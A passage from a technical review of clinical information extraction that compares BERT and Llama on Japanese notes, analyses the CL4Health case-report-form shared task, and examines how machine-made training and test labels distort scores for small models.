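| Hb 8.1 g/dL and moderate nutritional disorder were observed | "Hb8" | "nutritional disorder" |
| The drainage volume was excessive | "excessive" | "excessive drainage volume" |

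In the first three rows, BERT mislabelled laboratory tests or blood cells as diseases. In the last row, it found the right place but marked only part of the phrase.

Shimizu and colleagues suggest that Llama keeps phrases whole because it writes out the sentence with the tags in place. They did not test this explanation, and other studies give reasons to doubt it. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuned BERT and Llama models on English notes and found that BERT made fewer errors about where a phrase begins or ends. Size may matter more than the way a model writes its answer. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine generative models on Japanese case reports. The eight with at least 13 billion parameters reached an F1 of 88 to 91% when overlapping phrases counted,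 against 84% for two BERT models and 83% for the ninth generative model, which had 1.8 billion parameters.

Generative models also need a high enough output limit. When Han and colleagues limited the output to 900 tokens, the models reached the limit before finishing their answers for about a fifth of the sentences. These sentences contained about half of the entities, and under this limit all nine generative models scored below both BERT models. A hospital could mistake the effect of this setting for a weakness of the model.

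### How far the labels can be trusted

Two annotators marked the disease names in the notes. On a sample of ten notes, they agreed exactly on 61 of 87 names (70%), or on 71 (82%) if overlapping phrases counted. Shimizu and colleagues call this highly consistent, but they don't say which names the 87 includes. If the 87 are the names one annotator marked, the other annotator's sensitivity would be 70%, close to Llama's score after training on case reports. If they are all the names either annotator marked, the F1 between the two for exact matches is 82%, the same as Llama's score after training on notes. Either way, a score far above 80% would mostly show that a model had learned these annotators' habits.

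What counts as a disease name also varies between studies. Ohno, Aomori and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Improvement of a Natural Language Processing Tool for Extracting Patient Narratives*, told annotators to mark changes in laboratory values when the text described them in words. Under that rule, the falling tumour markers would probably count as a disease name, and BERT's error would be in where it placed the phrase boundaries.

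### Scoring each author separately

An average can hide a model's failure on one doctor's notes. Suppose a model finds 75% of the disease names in the notes of nine doctors and 30% in those of a tenth. If each doctor's notes contain the same number of disease names, the model's overall sensitivity is 70.5%, only slightly below 75%, but a search that used the model to find patients with a complication would miss most of the tenth doctor's cases. Such differences are plausible because, according to *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control* (2025), clinicians' styles are often so distinctive that colleagues can recognise each other from their writing alone.

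Shimizu and colleagues therefore scored the models trained on case reports separately for each physician and each case. Llama's F1 varied little between physicians, while BERT's varied more and was very low for some. Both models' scores varied more between cases than between physicians, and Llama's dropped sharply on some cases. Unfamiliar diseases seem to be a bigger problem for Llama than unfamiliar writing styles.

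The study shows these differences in a chart without giving the figures, and some of the variation must be due to chance. Judging by the annotators' sample, ten notes contain roughly 90 disease names. Even if a model's true sensitivity were 70% for every physician, its measured sensitivity would typically differ by about 15 points between the best and worst of ten physicians. With 400 names per physician, the difference would be about 7 points. A hospital that repeats this test therefore needs more than ten notes per doctor. Its doctors will not all have written up the same ten cases, so it should compare doctors who see similar patients. It should also leave the tested doctors' notes out of the training set.

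Larger models are not always robust to changes in style. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold cases in a patient's voice, which lowered the accuracy of 12 open clinical models by about ten points. The larger models had no detectable advantage. However, a language model wrote the retellings, with a more random setting for the patients' voices than for the clinical version, and this may explain part of the loss.

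### Would real notes or a medical BERT change the result?

The physicians wrote their notes from exam cases, which tend to be complete and typical. Real notes contain copied text, omit details the physician forgot, and describe patients who don't match the textbook, so the loss in performance could be larger on a real ward.

Ohno and colleagues found a larger loss with real records, although they tested only the move from hospital text to case reports. They trained a general Japanese BERT on the sections of 12,004 pharmacists' records from a Tokyo hospital that record what patients say. The model reached an F1 of 82% on the same kind of record but 41% on 148 case reports from the public collection that Shimizu and colleagues also used. Part of this gap may arise because they shuffled individual sentences before dividing the data, so sentences from the same record could appear in both the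 training and test sets. Patients' own words also differ more from journal articles than physicians' notes do.

Increasing the training data from 1,200 to 12,004 records of the same kind raised the score on pharmacists' records from 67 to 82%, but the score on case reports only from 34 to 41%.

Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a BERT pretrained on medical text. Other studies give mixed evidence on whether such pretraining helps. On case reports, Han and colleagues found that a BERT pretrained on Japanese clinical records had an exact-match F1 of 76%, compared with 80% for one pretrained on Wikipedia. In *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on real notes from Dutch general practices, where a medical encoder scored 74% and a general one 69%. A Japanese clinical BERT might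 therefore have narrowed Llama's lead on the progress notes, but a gain of 5 points would have closed only half of it.

### Moving models between American hospitals

Medical pretraining did not prevent losses in a recent study of English notes. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT and Llama 3.1 8B to mark problems, treatments, tests and drugs. The training notes came from MIMIC-III and MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical reports. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, first for exact matches and then for overlapping ones.

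| Test notes | ClinicalBERT: exact | ClinicalBERT: overlapping | Llama: exact | Llama: overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (used in training) | 80.7 | 90.7 | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| MTSamples (used in training) | 82.7 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| UT Physicians | 69.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| i2b2 | 76.8 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 94.5 |
| Yale New Haven Health | 59.6 | 64.5 | 73.2 | 82.3 |

As in the Japanese study, the encoder, ClinicalBERT, lost more than Llama on new sources. On the UT Physicians notes, more than half of ClinicalBERT's loss disappeared when overlapping phrases counted as correct, so it often found the right place but marked too much or too little text. Counting overlaps hardly helped ClinicalBERT at Yale, so there it missed many entities altogether or gave them the wrong type. Llama also lost more than 10 points at Yale, but the Yale result is the least precise because it comes from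 only four patients' records.

The i2b2 notes are a weaker test of transfer than they appear because some come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-III. ClinicalBERT was trained on MIMIC-III, which may explain why its performance dropped less on i2b2 than on the UT Physicians notes.

Other models' scores have fallen by more or less than these when tested on notes from elsewhere. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* describes a BERT model that codes injury severity. Its F1 fell from 84% to 68% on 244 patients at another emergency centre, a drop the paper calls slight. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned at a sleep clinic in Bern scored 92% there and 88% on 250 American discharge summaries. The tasks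 differ too much to attribute the smaller drop to the model's larger size.

Despite its advantage, Llama is slower than BERT. Hu and colleagues found that, on one data-centre graphics card, BERT processed notes about four to ten times as fast as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Training on notes from more than one source can reduce the loss. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on only one of the two collections, its average exact-match F1 was 80.6% on the UT Physicians notes and 80.1% on i2b2, about 5 points lower than after training on both. Training on both also gave the model more examples, so the gain may come from the amount of text as well as its variety. Hospitals that cannot pool their notes can train locally and share only the changes to the model's parameters. With the better of the two methods they tested for this, Llama scored 84.0% and 86.0%, close to the result of pooling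 the notes.

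## Filling a 134-item form from ten labelled records

Shimizu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on roughly a hundred documents, but a hospital setting up a new research form may have only a handful of completed copies. The CL4Health workshop (2025) built a shared task (a competition on common data) around this problem. The form has 134 items, such as heart rate, haemoglobin and chronic lung disease, about patients who come to an emergency department with breathlessness. Each item has a list of permitted answers, which always includes "unknown".

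All the labelled notes come from San Giovanni Bosco Hospital in Turin. According to CL4Health, teams received ten notes with completed forms for training, 80 more for development and 2,667 notes without labels. The final test used another 200 notes. Teams could work in Italian or English. Professional translators translated the labelled notes into English.

Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues prepared the labelled notes and give an example in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (2026). The patient is alert but at times confused, with a blood pressure of 110/70 and an oxygen saturation of 94%. Clinicians filled in six items from this note and marked the other 128 "unknown". The note also says "No pain symptoms at PLACE", where PLACE stands for something the anonymisers removed. The clinicians marked the form's chest pain item "unknown", so the scorer would count "no" as an error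 even if the patient had no chest pain.

### How much of the form stays empty

Across all 290 labelled notes, "unknown" is the correct answer for 96.4% of items, which leaves about five filled items per note. The organisers' *task definition* gives a similar figure of 95%. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026), which describes one team's entry, puts the median at about 12 filled items per note, which would make "unknown" correct only 91% of the time. That is almost certainly a mistake. If half of the 80 development notes had 12 or more filled items, the total would be at least 480, but the paper's own counts of correct answers and misses add up to 364, or 4.6 per note.

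Some items are empty because the organisers' anonymisation removed the links between notes on the same patient. A system therefore has to fill the form from one note at a time, and a short triage note rarely contains laboratory results. A hospital that combined all of a patient's notes would fill more items, but it would also find more contradictions, because a patient's condition changes during the stay.

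Ten notes can't provide examples for most items on the form. If an item is filled in 5% of notes, the chance that ten random notes contain no example of it is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A hospital would need 59 notes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, or 299 notes if the item is filled in only 1% of them. Even then, if the only example is a "yes", the model has no example of a "no". The ten training notes have just under 80 filled items in total, so more than 50 of the 134 items must lack an example. The real number is higher because some items, such as heart rate, are filled in more than one note. About a quarter of the items aren't filled in any of the 290 notes.

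### Why accuracy is the wrong score

A program that answers "unknown" to every item finds nothing, yet it is 96.3% accurate on the 290 notes. Kaczmarek and colleagues compared it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompted without examples, one item at a time. The model was 92.0% accurate. These two accuracies correspond to the following numbers for an average note.

| What the note contains | What Llama did | Items per note |
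|---|---|---|
| No answer | Left the item unknown | 121.2 |
| No answer | Entered a value | 8.0 |
| An answer | Entered the right value | 2.1 |
| An answer | Missed it or entered a wrong value | 2.7 |

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' results, the model found 43% of the answers, but at most 21% of the values it entered were right. It therefore entered at least twice as many values as the notes supported, which suggests the opposite of their description of the model as cautious and biased towards "unknown".

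The shared task therefore uses macro F1. For each item, F1 is worked out separately for every answer, including "unknown", and then averaged. Suppose that 10 of 200 notes answer "yes" to an item and the other 190 don't mention it:

| | Accuracy | F1 for "unknown" | F1 for "yes" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always answers "unknown" | 95% | 97% | 0% | 49% |
| Model that finds 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags 4 other notes | 96% | 98% | 60% | 79% |

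The two have similar accuracy, but their macro F1 differs by 30 points. The example also shows that an empty form scores above zero. On the 290 notes, its macro F1 is 35%, so a system that scores 55% is only 20 points better than leaving the form empty.

The same pattern appears in a larger collection from the same hospital, described in *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians labelled 5,746 notes using a 132-item form for breathlessness and loss of consciousness. On the 857 development notes, the best macro F1 was 70%, against 40% for an empty form. The system that achieved it had an accuracy of 97.1%, below the empty form's 97.8%.

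Macro F1 also has a drawback because it gives rare items the same weight as common ones. The shared task's 200 test notes contain just under 1,000 filled items, so each of the 134 items on the form is filled about seven times on average, and many are presumably filled only once or twice. A single note can change the score for such an item considerably, so a gap of a point or two between teams means little.

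### How the teams did

Twelve research groups took part, according to FBK's *Artificial intelligence for emergency medicine* (2026). Seven presented papers at CL4Health, and most of the titles describe ways of prompting a model. The table combines results on the English test notes reported by Zabolotnii and by Sommer, Till and Matthes in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (2026).

| Entry | Model | Where it ran | Macro F1 |
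|---|---|---|---|
| Aurum, the winner | Qwen3-Max | Hosted | 68% |
| StructCore | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion parameters | Hosted | 63% |
| Best local entry | Not named | Local | 57% |
| sebis | MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | Local | 55% |

The best local entry was 11 points behind the winner. The sebis model is slightly larger than the models usually called small, so a hospital using a smaller one in the same way would probably get a lower score.

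### StructCore: a summary first, then fixed rules

Small models often lose track of a long form. In preliminary tests, Zabolotnii asked a 4-billion-parameter model for all 134 answers at once, and more than 30% of its outputs were in an invalid format. StructCore gives the model an easier task. In the first stage, the model summarises the note under nine headings, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications, and its instructions are to include only facts stated in the note. In the second stage, an ordinary program turns the summary into a completed form:

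1. It splits each line into a name and a value, such as "Heart Rate" and "105 bpm (tachycardic)".
2. It matches the name to one of the 134 items, using lists of synonyms and abbreviations.
3. It applies rules that add or remove answers. Eight or more drugs, for example, count as treatment with multiple drugs. An entry for active cancer stays only if the text contains both a cancer term and a sign of activity, such as chemotherapy.
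4. It converts each value to a permitted answer, here "tachycardic", and enters "unknown" for everything else.

The same summary always produces the same form, and a reader can trace each entry to a line and a rule. But the program can't recover a fact that the summary leaves out.

The rules that remove answers cut false entries for four items from 46 to 14 in the 80 English development notes. Rules that infer answers are riskier. One fills in cardiovascular disease based on a patient's treatment, and that item had 13 false entries in the Italian notes. No other item had more.

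With Mistral Large 3, StructCore made 236 correct entries and 170 false ones on the English development notes and missed 128, for a precision of 58% and a sensitivity of 65%. Zabolotnii attributes more than 85% of errors to facts missing from the summary. This can't be right for these notes, because misses make up only 43% of the errors and false entries make up the other 57%.

A version of StructCore with the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 is more relevant to hospitals. It ran on a laptop with 18 GB of memory and took about eight seconds per note. On the ten training notes, it made 57 correct entries and 13 false ones, and missed 22. Its macro F1 was 65%, compared with 68% for Google's hosted Gemini Flash. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the same ten notes were also used to debug the system. All ten outputs were in a valid format, but ten successes are compatible with a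 true failure rate of up to about 26%. The laptop also processed the 80 development notes in under 12 minutes, but the paper gives no score for that run.

### What ten examples add

The sebis team used MedGemma without fine-tuning. For each item, the team first prompted the model to decide whether the note contained the information. If the model answered yes, the team used a second prompt to extract the value. Both prompts included all ten labelled notes as examples, with their answers for that item.

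Sommer and colleagues tested the examples and the presence check separately. They report correct, false and missed entries as percentages that add up to 100, which is enough to calculate precision and sensitivity.

| Version | Precision | Sensitivity | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no presence check | 7% | 96% | 33% |
| Presence check only | 28% | 77% | 42% |
| Ten examples only | 44% | 81% | 57% |
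| Ten examples and presence check | 48% | 73% | 60% |

Without examples or the presence check, the model filled in far too many items. The paper calls this version "overly conservative", but its figures show the opposite. Adding examples brought most of the improvement. Adding the presence check as well raised precision slightly but lowered sensitivity, so a hospital that considers omissions worse than false entries might leave the check out.

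The gain from examples may be smaller than it looks. Labruna and colleagues also prompted the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma without examples, one item at a time, and reached 67%, compared with 33% in the sebis setup. They used different notes, in Italian, and an empty form scores about five points more on their data, but this leaves most of the gap unexplained. Something else in the sebis setup, such as the wording of the prompt, may have made its score without examples unusually low. If so, the examples partly corrected a problem that a better prompt would have avoided.

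It is also unclear which notes produced the sebis table. The paper says they came from the official training set, but that set has only ten notes, and all ten were in the prompt as examples. If the team scored the model on those notes, the prompt contained the answers. A macro F1 of 60% seems low for a model given the answers, so the team may have used the 80 development notes instead. On the final test, the full system scored 55%.

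Grouping the questions is an improvement that needs fewer resources. Labruna and colleagues tried three ways of asking for the 132 items on the 857 notes, using two data-centre graphics cards. They also compared MedGemma with Gemma 3, the general model it is built on.

| Items per prompt | MedGemma: macro F1 | Gemma 3: macro F1 | MedGemma: running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.0% | 60.2% | 31 hours |
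| One clinical group, such as laboratory results | 70.2% | 67.2% | 3 hours |
| All 132 | 66.9% | 67.5% | 1.5 hours |

Medical pretraining raised scores by 7 points when the model answered items one at a time and by 3 points when it answered them in groups, but it didn't help when the model had to answer all of them at once. Adding a one-sentence description of each item, written by MedGemma itself, mostly lowered the scores. Labruna and colleagues had not yet published how closely their annotators agreed, so it is hard to tell how far any of these systems is from human performance.

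Hospitals with more labelled records can fine-tune a model. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning for models of around 1 billion parameters on 20 clinical tasks, including form filling. According to Zabolotnii's account of that study, fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters can outperform general models with 32 billion. A larger model can also label the unlabelled notes, though it introduces errors. Some labels, such as whether a patient was readmitted, are already in the hospital record, but labels for most items on a research form are not.

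### Keyword rules against 26 small models

A hospital with few labels sometimes does better without a language model. In *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models*, Marchal, Janes and colleagues (2026) searched notes on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They checked each of 200 sections from discharge summaries for 85 terms, including drugs, symptoms and breathing tests. The terms were about as sparse as the answers in the Turin notes, with 4.6% of the 17,000 possible labels present.

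The study tested 26 open models of up to 13 billion parameters, prompting each with a few examples and no further training. For comparison, it also tested keyword rules written to cover common abbreviations and synonyms, and a simple program that measures how closely a section's wording matches each term. The last column gives the share of sections with all 85 labels right.

| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | Micro F1 | All labels right |
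|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 65% | 54% | 59% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, the best small model by F1 | 44% | 33% | 38% | 44.0% |
| Word matching | 23% | 84% | 36% | 0.0% |
| Hammer 2.1 7B | 89% | 20% | 33% | 46.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 7% | 10% | 8% | 39.5% |
| Five models that found no terms | none | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |

Five models returned no terms at all but still got more sections completely right than Qwen3 4B did, because 91 of the 200 sections contained none of the terms. The empty answers may be a technical failure, since the models come from five different developers and it would be odd if none of them could recognise a single drug name. The prompt or the program that read the answers may not have suited these models.

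The keyword rules also had an advantage because all 200 sections came from the records of just three patients, where the same phrases probably recur. Rules written for these notes could miss much more at another clinic. Even on these notes, the best method depended on the term. The rules did best on drugs and onset symptoms, while Hammer did best on the subscores of a scale of everyday functioning. Marchal and colleagues therefore suggest combining methods.

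### Which notes get labelled

Even a few hundred labels can mislead if the labelled notes differ from the rest. In a Japanese primary-care study, only 802 of 2,020 notes had labels, and the unlabelled ones came from younger patients and particular clinics. A good score on the 802 is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on the other 60%.

The two Turin collections show how much the selection can change. They come from the same hospital and three-year period, and their forms are almost identical.

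| | 290 notes | 5,746 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per note | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Notes with nothing to fill in | 20% | 30% |
| Share of labels about the patient's history | 40% | 21% |
| Share of labels about laboratory results | 9% | 17% |

The smaller collection has roughly equal numbers of notes from seven categories, such as triage and specialist consultations. Labruna and colleagues count almost ten triage notes for every specialist consultation in the hospital's full archive. The larger collection also covers patients who lost consciousness, so the way the notes were chosen may not explain the whole difference.

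Notes answer 2% of items in the larger collection and 3.6% in the smaller one. Precision falls with prevalence, so if a model had the same sensitivity and specificity on both, a larger share of its entries would be false on the larger collection.

The shared task's ten training notes average almost eight filled items, compared with fewer than five in the development notes, so a model that learns from them may fill in too many items. A hospital has good reason to train on fuller notes, since they contain more examples of rare items, but it needs to test on a random sample of the notes the model will process, including the nearly empty ones.

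## Training and scoring small models on wrong labels

A hospital with ten labelled notes and thousands of unlabelled ones can have a large language model label the rest, then fine-tune a small model on those labels. In this form of distillation, the small model may learn the large model's mistakes. If the hospital also uses the large model's labels as the reference standard for testing, those mistakes distort the scores.

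### Large models as labellers

Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, trained BioBERT on machine-made labels for drugs, diseases and symptoms. They used 2,096 training documents, including 1,000 MIMIC-III notes of four types. They tested drug extraction on 202 discharge summaries, symptom extraction on progress notes from 35 cancer patients, and disease extraction on journal abstracts. The disease results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model works on clinical notes.

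Vedula and colleagues tested all 31 combinations of five labellers: four hosted models and a program that looks up terms in medical vocabularies. They accepted a phrase if any labeller in the combination had marked it. Adding labellers this way finds more entities but also accepts more wrong phrases. For diseases, OpenAI's o1-mini alone had a precision of 72% and a sensitivity of 86% on the development set, while all five labellers together had 44% and 93%. o1-mini alone worked best for diseases, and GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash worked best for drugs and symptoms.

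| Test | System | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | BioBERT, human labels | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Drugs | BioBERT, machine labels | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| Drugs | The labellers themselves | 91% | 79% | 84% |
| Diseases | BioBERT, human labels | 87% | 92% | 89% |
| Diseases | BioBERT, machine labels | 78% | 90% | 84% |
| Diseases | The labellers themselves | 79% | 86% | 82% |
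| Symptoms | BioBERT, machine labels | 80% | 59% | 68% |
| Symptoms | The labellers themselves | 78% | 69% | 73% |

Models trained on human labels scored 4 to 5 points higher than models trained on machine labels, but wrong machine labels may not explain the whole gap. The models with human labels were trained only on the collection they were tested on, so they could learn its annotators' habits. The models with machine labels were trained on a mixture of notes and abstracts.

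The paper's text also gives an F1 of 34% for symptoms, exactly half the figure in the table. Each of the other scores in that passage is the average of the scores for the human-label and machine-label versions. Symptoms had no human-label version, so the 34% is probably an average that counted the missing score as zero.

BioBERT took 0.14 seconds per note, compared with 1.66 for GPT-4o, 1.17 for Gemini and 0.58 for o1-mini. At the listed prices, a million notes would cost about $190 with BioBERT, $460 with Gemini, $15,900 with GPT-4o and $18,900 with o1-mini. BioBERT may not be cheaper than Gemini, however, because its figure assumes one rented graphics card at $4.74 an hour. The methods section mentions a four-card machine at $28 an hour, which would raise BioBERT's cost to about $1,090. Labelling the training documents with all three chosen labellers would cost roughly $75 in total if the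 documents were about as long as the notes in the cost test.

The distilled models reached an F1 of 88% for drugs, 73% for diseases and 70% for symptoms on notes from Stanford. This is weak evidence that they work at other hospitals, because medical students labelled only ten of those notes.

A hospital whose rules bar outside services can't send its notes to GPT-4o for labelling. It could instead run a large open model on its own hardware, if it has enough computing power. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to write question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned smaller open models on them.

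### When the model is right and the label is wrong

Two fourth-year medical students, both among the study's authors, reviewed a random sample of the cases where the model and the reference standard differed. The table omits their "partly correct" category.

| | Marked only by the model: number reviewed | Model right, label wrong | Marked only in the reference: number reviewed | Model right, label wrong |
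|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 78 | 82% | 91 | 2% |
| Drugs | 116 | 63% | 57 | 21% |
| Diseases | 120 | 73% | 49 | 4% |

Most of the apparent false positives were therefore real entities that the original annotators had left out. If the symptom percentages apply to the distilled model, its precision would rise from 80% to about 96% and its F1 from 68% to about 77%. Its sensitivity would still be only about 64%, because nearly all the symptoms it missed were real.

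A less favourable explanation is that the students usually accepted a disputed phrase as an entity, whoever had marked it. For symptoms, they accepted 82% of the phrases that only the model had marked and 81% of those that only the reference had marked. This could be because the original annotators overlooked many entities, or because the students defined "symptom" more broadly than the original guidelines did. The paper does not mention whether the students could see which answer was the model's.

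Vedula and colleagues conclude that their reported precision and F1 may be lower bounds. For F1, this doesn't follow from the review, because the students did not look for entities that both the model and the annotators had missed. Each such entity would lower the model's true sensitivity, and therefore its F1.

### What a small model inherits

Random mistakes in training labels do limited harm. If a labeller randomly misses one in ten mentions of enoxaparin, the other nine are still marked, and the small model learns to mark the drug. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (2025) tested this kind of error by assigning random collision types to some road-crash reports. Accuracy did not drop substantially until about 30% of the training labels were noisy.

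A large model's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. One phrase the drug model missed was "NG SL PRN" (nitroglycerin under the tongue as needed). If a labeller never recognises this shorthand, it leaves the phrase unmarked in every training note, and the small model learns that the phrase is not a drug.

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) measured how much such mistakes carry over to models trained on them. They used two open models, with 120 and 235 billion parameters, to label four text collections, then trained encoders on those labels. None of the collections contained clinical notes, and the closest was a set of PubMed abstracts with diseases and chemicals marked. All figures are F1 scores.

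| Text | Large model, prompted | Encoder trained on its labels | Encoder trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (news and other text) | 66% | 66% | 82% |
| NoiseBench (news) | 84% | 84% | 95% |
| PubMed abstracts | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 70% | 80% |

The encoders scored about as well as the large models that labelled their training data, and 9 to 17 points lower than the same encoders trained on human labels. To see where the errors came from, Merdjanovska and colleagues also had the large models label the test text, then compared where the large models and the encoders made mistakes.

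| Encoder's error | Share at places where the labeller had also erred |
|---|---|
| Partly marked entity | 81% |
| Missed entity | 79% |
| Marked something that is not an entity | 63% |
| Wrong type of entity | 55% |

A hospital that labels notes with a large model should therefore expect a small model trained on those labels to leave out much of what the large one leaves out. The percentages probably overstate how many errors come from the labels, though, because some passages are hard for any model. A fairer test would count how often an encoder trained on human labels fails on the same passages. Still, the much higher scores with human labels show that many of the errors were avoidable.

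In Vedula and colleagues' study, BioBERT scored slightly higher than its labellers on drugs and diseases but lower on symptoms. Its sensitivity for drugs was 85%, compared with 79% for the labellers, as one would expect if some of the labellers' omissions were random.

### Leaving doubtful labels out of training

During training, a program computes a loss for each token, which is large when the model gives the token's label a low probability. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average. If "enox" carries the wrong label "not an entity" and the model gives that label a probability of 40%, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and the adjustment pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues multiply each token's loss by a weight:

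loss = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) ÷ n

Here ℓ is a token's loss, n is the number of tokens, and w is 1 or 0. A weight of 0 removes the token from that step of training. The program sets the weights as follows:

1. If the model's current answer matches the label, the weight is 1.
2. If they differ, the program compares the model's confidence in its own answer with a threshold. It estimates the threshold from the training data by fitting two overlapping curves to the confidence scores, one for labels that are probably right and one for labels that are probably wrong.
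3. If the confidence is above the threshold, the weight is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

Surprisingly, the last step keeps labels that the model confidently contradicts, although a confident contradiction would seem the better sign of a wrong label. Anyone who reuses the method should check this step against the published code.

One version applies the rule only to tokens labelled "not an entity", to catch missed entities, and another applies it only to tokens labelled as entities. A single threshold for both groups worked poorly because most tokens are not entities and the two groups have different confidence scores.

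The best version for each collection raised the average F1 of DistilBERT, a compact encoder, by 0.8 to 2.0 points, which is a small part of the F1 lost to wrong labels. On the PubMed abstracts, F1 rose from 69.6% to 70.7%, compared with 83.6% for human labels. These gains are optimistic estimates because the best version can be identified only from the test scores. The version for missed entities, which Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend as the default, raised F1 by about 0.7 points on average but slightly lowered it on NoiseBench. When they removed every token whose label was wrong, F1 came close to the score with clean labels. Removing labels known to be wrong therefore helps much more than guessing which are wrong from the model's confidence, but a person has to identify them.

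### A perfect model with a sensitivity of 67%

Wrong labels in a test set can make a good model look bad. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes describe a complication, and a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity produces the reference standard. The labeller would be expected to miss 10 of the complications and wrongly flag 45 other notes. A model that classified every note correctly would then match only 90 of the 135 notes labelled positive, for a measured sensitivity of 67%.

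| | Labelled as a case | Labelled as no case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a case | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really no case | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A perfect model flags exactly the 100 real cases. The reference standard has 135 cases, and the model flags 90 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 90/135, or 67%. Its measured precision is 90% and its F1 is 77%, while its measured specificity falls only to 98.8%.

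If the model and the labeller make their errors independently, the general formula is:

measured sensitivity = [a × A × p + (1 − b) × (1 − B) × (1 − p)] ÷ [A × p + (1 − B) × (1 − p)]

The model's true sensitivity and specificity are a and b, the labeller's are A and B, and p is the prevalence. For a perfect model, a and b are both 1, and the formula for measured sensitivity reduces to the labeller's precision. When 2% of notes contain the finding, the precision of these labels falls to 27%, and a perfect model would seem to miss almost three out of four cases.

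*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated errors in the labels that language models extract from radiology reports, using 10,000 cases per simulation. At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect model's measured sensitivity fell from 100% to 53% as the labeller's specificity fell from 100% to 90%, even though the labeller found every diseased case. The abstract attributes the 53% to a specificity of 95%, but that would give 69%. At a prevalence of 30%, measured sensitivity never fell below 79%. At a prevalence of 90%, the problem shifted to specificity, and a labeller that missed a tenth of the diseased cases cut the perfect model's measured specificity to 53%.

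Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that wrong labels usually make models look worse than they are. That conclusion depends on the label errors being independent of the model's errors, as they were in the random trials. If the errors are independent, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% has a measured sensitivity of 65% when scored against the labeller from the table. Depending on how far the errors overlap, the measured sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

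Overlap is likely when a small model has learned from the labeller that also produced the test labels. In the extreme case, the small model is an exact copy:

| | True sensitivity | True precision | Measured sensitivity | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 100% | 67% | 90% |
| Copy of the labeller | 90% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

A hospital that used these scores to choose between the two models would pick the worse one. It can train a model on machine-generated labels, but it needs people to label the test notes.

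When cases are rare, a clinician can improve the labels with little work by checking every positive one. In the example, the clinician reads 135 notes instead of 1,000 and removes the 45 false positive labels. The perfect model's measured sensitivity then rises to 100%, but its measured precision stays at 90% because the ten cases the labeller missed still count as false positives.

### When people disagree

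Human labels contain errors too. Even highly experienced clinicians label the same case differently. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to bias, differences of judgement and slips.

*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) gives a rare count of an expert's errors. A senior neurologist and a pre-medical student independently checked 100 notes for 17 features, such as weakness or poor coordination. They agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 labels (90.3%). The neurologist then reviewed the other 165, keeping their own answer in 93 cases and accepting the student's in 72. By this count, the neurologist had been wrong on at least 4% of all labels and the student on at least 5%. The true difference between their error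 rates may be smaller, because the neurologist was judging their own disagreements with the student.

This comparison is impossible when only one person labels the notes. The Portuguese test of Elvas and Carvalho rests on 149 entities marked by a single oncology specialist. Under looser matching, 205 of the 302 entities returned by the encoder, MediAlbertina, had no match. If a fifth of those were real entities that the specialist had missed, its F1 would rise from 43% to 56%. The Llama models returned between 63 and 120 entities each. If a fifth of their unmatched entities were also real, their F1 would rise to no more than about 22%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

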